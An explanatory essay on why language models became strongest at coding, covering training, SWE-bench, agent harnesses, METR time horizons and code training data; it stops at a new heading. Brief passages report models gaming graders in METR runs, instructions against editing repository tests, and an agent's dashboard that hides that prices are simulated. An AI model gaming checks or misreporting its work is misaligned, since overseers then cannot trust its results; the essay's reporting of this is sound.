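# Why coding became the strongest domain of large language models, and how far the lead extends to machine learning research

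## How a language model learns to write code, and the explanation to be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, including source code. By most accounts, programming is the work in which the models became useful earliest and can handle the longest tasks.

Researchers and engineers have a stock explanation for why language models are strongest at coding, with several parts that are easy to conflate. Some also use it to argue that this strength extends to machine learning research engineering, which means writing, running and debugging the code behind machine learning experiments. AI companies develop their next models through this kind of work, so it matters a good deal whether the claim is true. Judging it requires some understanding of how a model learns and how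 to tell whether its code is correct.

### Three stages of training

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, which can be whole words, parts of words, or symbols such as a bracket. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a long run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*. A probability of one half gives one bit, one eighth gives three, and 0.97 gives about 0.04. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over all tokens, and pretraining reduces it.

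Given the start of a Python function, `def area(width, height): return width *`, a model that has seen many such functions will put most of its probability on `height` as the next token. It learns this from examples, without anyone explaining multiplication or rectangles. To predict well, it has to learn whatever makes the next token predictable, which in code includes the rules of the language, the names already in use and sometimes the program's purpose. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes pretraining, when this learning happens, as the stage that determines how good a model can ever become.

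After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably carry out requests. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on examples of a request followed by a good answer. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) document a small case in *SWE-bench*. They collected 19,000 pairs from 37 public Python projects. Each pair matched an issue (a bug report or feature request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the patch, or set of line changes, that resolved it. About 10,000 pairs were short enough to use. Before this training, CodeLlama, an open model specialised in code, typically answered such an issue with placeholder text or unrelated code. Afterwards, about half the patches from the new version, SWE-Llama, could be applied to the files they were supposed to change, though very few were correct.

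Reinforcement learning needs no example of a good answer. The model makes an attempt, a procedure scores it (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. For code, the score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with an expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a test from sympy, a Python library for algebra, for a function that used to crash on an ordinary fraction. The one-line test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

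These methods give the model very different amounts of information. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, points out that an example shows the correct continuation at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives a single bit for the whole program and does not show where the fault is. When the model works through a long task on its own, the reward also comes late. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, note that such an attempt may take tens or hundreds of steps before the tests determine the reward. They therefore first trained their models on recorded runs in which stronger models had repaired bugs, and then used reinforcement learning, with another model grading the intermediate steps.

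### From completing code to working on it

GitHub Copilot, an early commercial use of these models, suggested the next few lines inside a programmer's editor. The programmer decided whether to keep them, ran the program and dealt with the error messages. In a coding agent, the model also does those jobs. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) say in *SWE-agent* that a model acts as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. The model still only writes text. The software around it, called the harness (some writers say "scaffold"), carries out the actions the text specifies, and its core is a loop.

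In SWE-agent, the harness starts each turn by sending the model the task, some instructions and a record of the run so far. The model writes a short thought and one command. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the record. Search commands look for file names or for strings inside files and return at most 50 hits. Another command opens a file in a window of 100 lines, and an edit command replaces a range of lines with new text. After an edit, the harness displays the changed lines, but if a syntax checker finds that the edit has broken the file, the harness discards the edit and prompts the model for another. Because every token in the record takes computation to process and irrelevant ones can distract the model, the harness shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each. The loop ends when the model submits its work or, in these experiments, when the run has cost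 four dollars.

According to *Knowledge as Code* (2026), a coding agent stores what it learns during a session in the code it writes, and its weights do not change.

### One bug report, from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a public Python tool that generates software documentation. Its extension napoleon turns the notes that programmers attach to their functions into formatted pages, and a setting, `napoleon_use_param`, controls how a function's parameters appear. Someone reported that with the setting on, napoleon did not properly format the heading "Other Parameters". The report included code to reproduce the fault and a snippet of the source code that seemed to cause it. Jimenez and colleagues turned this issue into a test case for language models.

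An agent would start with the report and the whole repository, which holds the project's files and the record of changes to them. In the Sphinx cases, the repository averages about 1,500 files and 423,000 lines. Using SWE-agent's commands, the agent might search for "Other Parameters", find the file `docstring.py` in the napoleon extension, and open it near line 684 to see the function that handles that section. The same file has a function for ordinary parameters that looks up the setting before choosing a layout. The natural repair is to make the faulty function do the same, as the programmer who fixed Sphinx did. The agent would make the edit, rerun the reporter's example to see whether the heading now comes out right, and submit.

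Jimenez and colleagues recorded a failed attempt by SWE-Llama, which they ran without any loop. The model received the issue and the right file, 20,882 tokens altogether, and had to produce a patch in one go. It changed the correct function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The fault would probably have looked fixed to the person who filed the report, but anyone who kept the setting off would have got the wrong layout. One of the tests checks the output when the setting is off, and the patch failed it.

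To count as a solution, a patch must pass every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the sympy line above, show whether the patch has fixed the bug. They fail on the code as it was when the bug was reported and pass once the programmer's own fix is in place. Pass-to-pass tests show whether the patch has broken something that used to work. They pass both before and after the programmer's fix. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else, which Jimenez and colleagues call "Breaking Resolved", does not count as a solution.

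The agent does not see these tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that in its own runs the institute also tells the model not to modify the tests in the repository, because the project's own versions will decide the grade.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 cases of this kind. To build it, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests, which are patches that contributors propose to a project's maintainers, from twelve popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix. They discarded cases that would not install, cases in which no test went from failing to passing, and cases whose tests called functions that only the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess the names. In the median remaining case,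 the issue is 140 words long, the repository has almost 1,900 files, and the programmer's fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. A solution must pass one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Open-source projects had already produced the problems, the answers and the tests in the ordinary course of their work.

OpenAI later paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the cases for vague issues and unfair tests, which produced a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. The subset is a narrow sample of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of its cases come from one project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions that other teams have since built for more programming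 languages, for issues that include images and for longer tasks. The original set was hard enough to show early on how much a harness adds. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of it when it had to write each patch in one go, and 12.47% when it worked inside SWE-agent.

### The explanation in numbered premises

The stock explanation, with its extension to machine learning, runs as follows.

1. Public code is plentiful and varied.
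2. Code is regular, and so easier to learn than most other material.
3. A machine can check whether code is correct.
4. Programmers do their work through tools that take in and give out text.

Hence language models became stronger at coding than at most other kinds of work.

5. Machine learning research engineering shares these properties.

Hence the lead in coding carries over to machine learning research engineering.

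The claim that code is plentiful rests on open source. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow among the sources of training material. Besides finished programs, a public repository keeps its past changes, the issues that prompted them and the tests that came with them. Brand and Denain mention open datasets of such issues and pull requests. A model can therefore see in pretraining how programs are repaired as well as the finished result. Open-source code is also varied, and SWE-bench's twelve repositories alone include a web framework, an astronomy package and a plotting library.

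Zhao argues that the strictness and regularity of code help a model learn it. Code might be expected to be among the hardest things for a machine to produce, since one misplaced character can make a program useless and a line may depend on another hundreds of lines away. But every valid program follows the rules of its language exactly. Errors are also local. A type error, such as text where the program needs a number, points to a particular line, while nothing comparable marks where the meaning of an English sentence goes wrong. Finally, parts of a program keep their meaning when a programmer moves them. A sorting function that changes nothing outside itself does the same thing in a web server as in a data pipeline, so what a model learns from one codebase stays useful in the next.

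In this explanation, automatic checking provides rewards during training without human judges, and lets an agent find its own mistakes during use. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts such rewards with those used to train models to follow instructions, which often depend on people's preferences. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, gives automatic checking more weight than any other property. On that account, current systems are strong wherever they can run a test suite, reproduce a crash or check code with a compiler, and the difficulty of the task matters less.

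People who accept the premise do not all interpret it the same way. Zhao ranks tasks by the feedback they offer and puts compilation and type checking at the top because they settle every case immediately. Zhao puts testing one level lower because passing a test doesn't prove that a program is correct. Zhao also doubts that the pass-or-fail reward explains much, and instead credits the dense information in existing code.

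The SWE-agent paper helps explain the premise about text-based tools. In it, Yang and colleagues contrast robots, which have to move motors in a physical world that sets hard limits, with digital environments, which designers can reshape to suit the user. The models of 2024 could not see well enough to operate programs with windows and buttons, but they did not need to for programming, because searching, editing and testing all work from a command line. On Bash Only, a leaderboard on SWE-bench's website, each model gets only a problem and a bash shell, a program that accepts typed commands. *Knowledge as Code* adds that code takes effect when a computer runs it, whereas somebody has to read a written plan and carry it out.

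The premise about machine learning research engineering is that it resembles other coding work. Researchers write most of their experiments in Python and publish much of the code. They start training runs from a command line, and a script prints a score at the end. One of SWE-bench's twelve repositories, scikit-learn, is a machine learning library and accounts for 229 of the cases. The forecast is that models should be as strong in a field with the same properties, which holds only if those properties produced the lead in coding. It covers engineering but not research judgement, which means deciding which experiment is worth running and what its result shows.

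## In what sense coding is the strongest domain

The usual explanation assumes that language models are stronger at coding than at most other work. "Stronger" could mean that models come closer to human experts in coding, complete longer coding tasks, succeed more reliably, or are used more for coding. In figures from 2026, the answer differs for each of these measures. Mathematics has probably overtaken coding in how close models come to human experts. Coding looks strongest in the length of tasks that models complete, but the best-known measure of task length covers almost no other kind of work.

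### Scores against experts

For several years, SWE-bench was the coding benchmark people quoted. When Jimenez and colleagues published it in 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Scores on the later Verified subset rose fast. A commenter in the forum thread tdo's *Shortform* (2025) put the best result at about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% after GPT-5 came out that August. By early 2026 the leading models were close to the ceiling, and in February OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

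OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, mostly ones that models kept failing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 or one in six of the whole set, had material faults in their tests or wording. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the cases. A score near 100% was therefore no longer good evidence that a model could repair unfamiliar software.

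Harder suites also have flaws. SWE-bench Pro uses longer problems modeled on company software and keeps some of them private, but in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew an earlier recommendation. FrontierSWE poses a small number of very large, open-ended problems and gives partial credit. DeepSWE consists of 113 original tasks whose solutions were never merged into any project. Four models from four companies score between 71.4% and 72.3% on its leaderboard, so its scores no longer separate them.

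ExpertCrowd-SWE is a benchmark by Vrdoljak and colleagues at Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers. Each of its 100 tasks is a change request that an engineer wrote for a real project, with that engineer's solution and a grader. The median request is 148 words, about the same as a SWE-bench issue, but the median solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench. The grader adds up weighted criteria. It caps the score, for example at 0.60, if a change misses something the task's author marked as essential, and gives zero if the agent breaks a basic condition, such as not changing the project's own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 46.5%.

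None of these is quite a score against human experts. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the engineer's solution gets full marks by construction. This proves that someone who knew the codebase could do the task, but it doesn't show how another good engineer would do with the same short ticket and no internet connection. Toptal's team also picked the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current models, so 67% would be a poor estimate of how Opus 5.5 does on a typical request.

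The case that models have reached expert level is stronger for mathematics than for coding. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its collection of research-level problems, saturated, meaning that models now solve too much of it for it to measure further progress. The comparison slightly favors mathematics, because mathematicians set those problems before the strongest current models existed, while Toptal chose its tasks when such models were available. There is also evidence from outside benchmarks. In late November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, *AI #196* (2026), that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in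 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. If the claim is correct, a model has helped to prove something that no expert had managed to prove, and no coding benchmark contains a problem of that kind.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale and has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The best model in one field is therefore not necessarily the best in the other. The index ranks models against each other, so Astra's higher mathematics score doesn't mean that it is closer to a professional mathematician than to a professional programmer.

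### Length of task

People who say that coding is ahead often have in mind a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the chart's unit, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR explains the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate. Then it runs the model six times on each task, and human reviewers rescore runs in which the model gamed the grader,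 a step that can move the estimate. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which in one common form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where *t* is the human time and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each model. The probability is one half where *b*·log₂ *t* equals *a*, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% success the term in brackets has to be about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b).

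For example, in August 2025 tdo listed METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a little over 40%. The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

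The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, so it doesn't directly show how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so a new hire or a freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours, but somebody who knew the code might need much less.

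Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench as the three sources of the original tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes SWAA as 66 single steps of software work that each take a person one to 30 seconds. RE-Bench poses machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, which METR also built, helps fill the range between them. In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with more long tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it (METR, 2026). The new suite still consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The headline horizon combines all three, so it can't show whether models are weaker at machine learning work than at ordinary programming.

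Most of the values in the series come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file, and the last value comes from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
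| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling about every five months. The figures in the last two rows are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the suite had too few tasks that the model reliably fails to set a firm upper bound. It had only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and many of those times were guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once. In its *Progress Report* (2026) METR called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and when it added Mythos Preview in May it warned that measurements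 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Two independent reanalyses help show which of METR's findings are solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much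 easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On Fithian's reading, the advance since o1 is a bigger achievement than earlier gains that looked equal in size.

Time horizons beyond a few days may not mean much. In January Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and a few weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she raised that to over 100 hours. But she doubts that length means the same thing for very long software tasks as for short ones. One person has to keep a whole one-hour debugging job in mind, while a month-long project splits into tickets that several people or agents can work on in parallel. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore make progress on a project of almost any size.

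This evidence shows how fast models improve at software, but it is much less informative about how software compares with other fields. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When METR published the original chart in March 2025, it wrote in its post on the paper that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. The tasks in the chart also had to suit METR's method. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences from real work that METR itself had listed: every task is scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a scarce resource. Programming meets those conditions more easily than negotiating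 or managing people does, so a chart built this way was likely to centre on coding.

METR has started to address this. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covers abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, but like the other evidence, they suggest that models are weaker at work that depends on judgement than at coding.

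### Reliability

A 50% chance of success is too low for work that nobody will check. The 80% horizon is a better guide for such work, and it is always much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview, compared with at least 16 hours for the 50% horizon.

Naam argues that even four hours is far too high. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents, and from these he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extrapolate METR's chart to newer models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave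 a gap of three to four times. That remaining gap is plausible, because real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks and METR's own research found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its size is uncertain, though, because the benchmark estimates are extrapolated.

The company figures also cast doubt on the idea that agents are most dependable at coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tasks in these categories may differ in length and difficulty,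 and a good summary is probably easier to produce than a good scheduler, so the ranking doesn't prove that models write better than they program.

Dependability drops further when the request leaves things out. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026) tested this with 60 tasks written by senior engineers, most of them in private company code. A request might only ask the agent to make something faster. Hidden criteria cover whether the code works and whether the agent noticed a risk, questioned a false assumption and reported honestly what it had checked. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes, and more than half of those criteria concern something other than working code. One failure the paper describes is a dashboard for stock alerts that looks finished but has no notice that every price is simulated.

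On sudo L7, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, the best result among 19 models, and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. Astra scores about 72% on DeepSWE, which tests whether the code works. Part of the gap comes from task selection, because Surge AI deliberately built sudo L7 from tasks that began with a frontier model's failure. But much of what sudo L7 tests would not affect whether code passes a test suite.

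A model's results also vary across attempts at the same task. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of seven models five times on every task, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit all five times. The four weakest models earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but scored 32% to 40% when partial credit was counted.

### Use

Coding agents have become a large expense inside AI companies. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. OpenAI sells these agents and its researchers don't pay for them, so the figures are better evidence of how much its staff like the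 tools than of what an ordinary firm would spend. They also don't compare coding with other uses.

It is harder to show that the tools save time than that people want them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 models than without AI. A follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up, but its estimate was less reliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to make the work much quicker, so the true gain was probably larger than the one METR measured.

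Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and take responsibility for the result, and these steps can limit how much a team releases even when it writes code much faster. If that explains the gap, language models' lead in coding is largest in the part of software work that was easiest to hand over to them.

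## Public code as training data

Public programming material is more unusual for how often it puts a problem next to its solution than for its quantity. The usual explanation for models' strength at coding starts from the fact that public code is plentiful and varied. But people have published even more prose, so if quantity were the main cause, models should be better at jobs that consist of writing prose than at programming.

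### How much code there is

GitHub hosted 630 million projects in October 2025, according to its annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). About 395 million projects are public, according to *GitHub Statistics 2026*, a compilation by the software vendor Panto. Software Heritage (2026), a nonprofit that archives publicly available source code, had 28 billion files by March 2026. When it had 27 billion, they came from 421 million projects and filled about two petabytes, according to its activity report for 2025.

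Only a small part of this code is worth training on. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack v2 mainly from a 2023 version of Software Heritage's archive to train the StarCoder2 models. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) puts the complete dataset at about 67.5 terabytes. In 32 popular languages, 6.5 terabytes remained after the team removed near-duplicates, and 1.9 terabytes went into training. The biggest cut was to HTML, the markup of web pages, which fell from 2.4 terabytes to 0.1. With some other sources added, the largest training set came to 913 billion distinct tokens, including about 6 billion from the whole of English Wikipedia.

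The companies that sell the strongest models don't publish their training mixtures, so figures for the share of code come from developers who release their models openly. In the newest figure, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), code made up 35% of the 23.8 trillion tokens on which the AI company Reflection pretrained Beam. Reflection had 7.2 trillion tokens of web text and 3.6 trillion of distinct code, so the average piece of code appeared more than twice in pretraining.

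*Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. JetBrains raised the share of code in the training mixture from 23% to 42% and then 59% as training went on, so code made up about a third of the 10.6 trillion tokens overall. General-purpose open models use much less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the share of code in the first-stage mixture as 12.0% for SmolLM3, 7.1% for OLMo 3 and 6.1% for Marin. PaLM, which Google introduced in 2022, had 5%, according to *Code*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter.

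A large share of code in the training data shows how much a developer wants the model to be good at programming, even if good code is scarce. Kojic and colleagues call high-quality data scarce and trained on their raw public code three times. Even with this repetition, raw code supplied about 958 billion tokens, little more than a quarter of the code in their mixture. The rest came from web pages that contain code and from datasets that they or others had derived from existing code or generated with models.

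### Problems next to their solutions

The Stack v2 is unusually well documented, so it shows what model developers can collect from public sources besides finished programs. These are its main programming sources, with token counts for the largest StarCoder2 model.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | What it puts together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 775 | The files of one project, with their comments |
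| Pull requests | 19.5 | A proposed change, the reviews and the revisions |
| Notebooks, structured | 14.7 | An explanation, the code and often its output |
| Issues | 11.1 | A bug report or request and the discussion of it |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | A question and its answers, with votes |
| Documentation | 1.6 | Manuals and tutorials for software |

The last five rows add up to only 6% of the training set, but much of the pairing of English with code happens inside ordinary source files, where programmers often write a sentence or two above a function to say what it does. BigCode had joined files at random for the first StarCoder model. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues kept each project's files together, so that the model could read a function in one file and a call to it in another. The model processed only about 4,000 tokens at a time for most of its training, which limited how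 much of a project it could connect.

Data scientists make heavy use of notebooks, which are documents that mix text, code and results. In the structured version, each piece of Python code follows the text that introduces it and precedes its output, so a model trains on the results of some programs as well as their code. Lozhkov and colleagues kept 4.6 million structured notebooks, along with 580,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site where much of the code trains machine learning models.

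On Stack Overflow the pairing is explicit. Each text contains the question, followed by the answers in random order, with each answer's vote count and a mark on the one the questioner accepted. The votes give the model some information about which answers other programmers found useful. To be included, a question needed at least three answers, and 11.4 million questions met this requirement and passed a further check that the answers matched.

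Pull requests have the richest structure. The text starts with the title and description, then gives the original code, usually only the parts that the change touches, and the changed lines. Next come the reviewers' comments, each with its file and line, and their verdict. If the author responds with a new version, its changes follow, and the cycle repeats until the text records whether the project merged the change or closed the request without merging it. To predict this text, a model has to anticipate a reviewer's objection from a flawed change, and a better change from the objection.

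Lozhkov and colleagues started from about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. They discarded requests from bots, requests that nobody had approved or merged, and very long ones. For variety, they also kept no more than about 100 from any single project. They put bug reports in separate documents, so a model trained on The Stack v2 rarely reads a report together with its patch unless the pull request repeats the report. GitHub records the link between the two, so the pairs can be rebuilt, as Jimenez and colleagues did to train SWE-Llama.

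The fix for the Sphinx bug described earlier, in which napoleon ignored a setting, shows how one change can yield many training examples. A model can learn to write the patch from the issue and the old file. It can also learn to restore the lines the patch added after someone deletes them, which is how models learn to complete code in the middle of a file. It can learn to write a test for the new function, the function from its test, or a commit message from the patch. Kojic and colleagues used several datasets of this sort, including ones for writing tests, commit messages and summaries of code. The projects in SWE-bench averaged more than 7,700 pull requests each.

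Far more exercises are possible than useful. A file with *n* positions allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to cut out a middle section, or about 50 million for a file of 10,000 characters. These exercises overlap almost completely, and a model soon gains little from repeating them. Kojic and colleagues used no dataset more than four times because they saw no gain beyond that.

### Why quantity is not enough

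Few other professions leave such a record. Models can train on public statutes and judgments, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data include a public legal dataset from NVIDIA. But a client's instructions, the first draft of a contract, and a senior lawyer's corrections and the reasons for them normally stay in the firm's files. Medical records are confidential. Scientists publish their papers, and academic PDFs make up 12.6% of OLMo 3's first-stage mixture, but they usually don't publish the analyses that failed along the way.

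Companies keep a great deal of commercial code private, but open-source projects leave a detailed public record. Their contributors often live far apart and have never met, so they put their requests, objections and corrections in writing, and the site they work on keeps them. Wikipedia also publishes its past edits and discussions, though an edit to an article seldom answers a specific request in the way that a patch answers a bug report. This comparison is based on how the professions work and doesn't measure how much models would gain from the drafts that other professions don't publish.

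Mathematics is a better test of whether the quantity of data explains ability, because figures for it are available for the same three open mixtures. It makes up 3.0% of the mixture for SmolLM3, 3.4% for OLMo 3 and 1.3% for Marin, less than half the share of code in each case. Web text makes up between 77% and 93%. If ability followed the amount of pretraining data, models would be best at tasks that use ordinary prose and worse at mathematics than at coding. Yet by 2026 they had probably come closer to experts in mathematics than in coding. Later stages of training add more mathematics, and some of what a model learns from code may help it there, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining data are unimportant, but some other property has to explain much of the difference between fields.

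Several teams have trained or compared models with different shares of code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) is the most careful of these studies, and it used small models of 374 million weights, with five training runs for each mixture. In one series, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90% were code. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of English web text plus up to the same amount of code.

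More code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. One such task is turning sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. On the harder cases in a simplified version of this task, the fitted line rises by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, but with the total amount of training data fixed, it was best at 40 to 50% code. Scores fell on general knowledge, on working out what a speaker implies, and on turning active sentences into passive ones. They fell even when code was added without reducing the amount of English, so a shortage of English cannot be the only reason.

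Other estimates of the best share for ordinary language tasks are lower. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) puts it at 15 to 25%, and Petty and colleagues cite a study by Aryabumi and colleagues in which performance on such tasks declined above 25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares shares of 25%, 35% and 45%. Among models with a billion weights, scores on two tests of everyday physical reasoning fell as the share rose (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), while scores on a test of social reasoning rose (0.51). The paper suggests that physical reasoning declined because code contains few descriptions of the physical world. The training data for Beam and Mellum 2 is well over 25% code, so their developers either accept some loss on other tasks or expect larger models and longer training to reduce it.

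Training on code may also prepare a model to use tools. A model calls a tool by writing a short structured message full of braces, quotation marks and colons. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that such sequences are common in code and rare in prose, so a model whose training data are 65% code produces them easily. If this proposed mechanism is right, public code helps agents even on tasks unrelated to programming.

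These experiments are better evidence about the side effects of code than about programming skill, and Petty and colleagues left out programming tasks altogether. The evidence on programming is harder to interpret. StarCoder2's largest training set was four times the size of its predecessor's, and its smallest model, with 3 billion weights, did better on most programming benchmarks than the older model with 15 billion. But Lozhkov and colleagues had also changed the model's design, and their middle-sized model did worse for its size than the other two, which they could not explain. Yang and colleagues conclude from work on scaling that code needs considerably more training data for a given model size than natural language does. A large supply of code therefore matters, even if it can't account for the lead by itself.

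### Copies, poor code and licences

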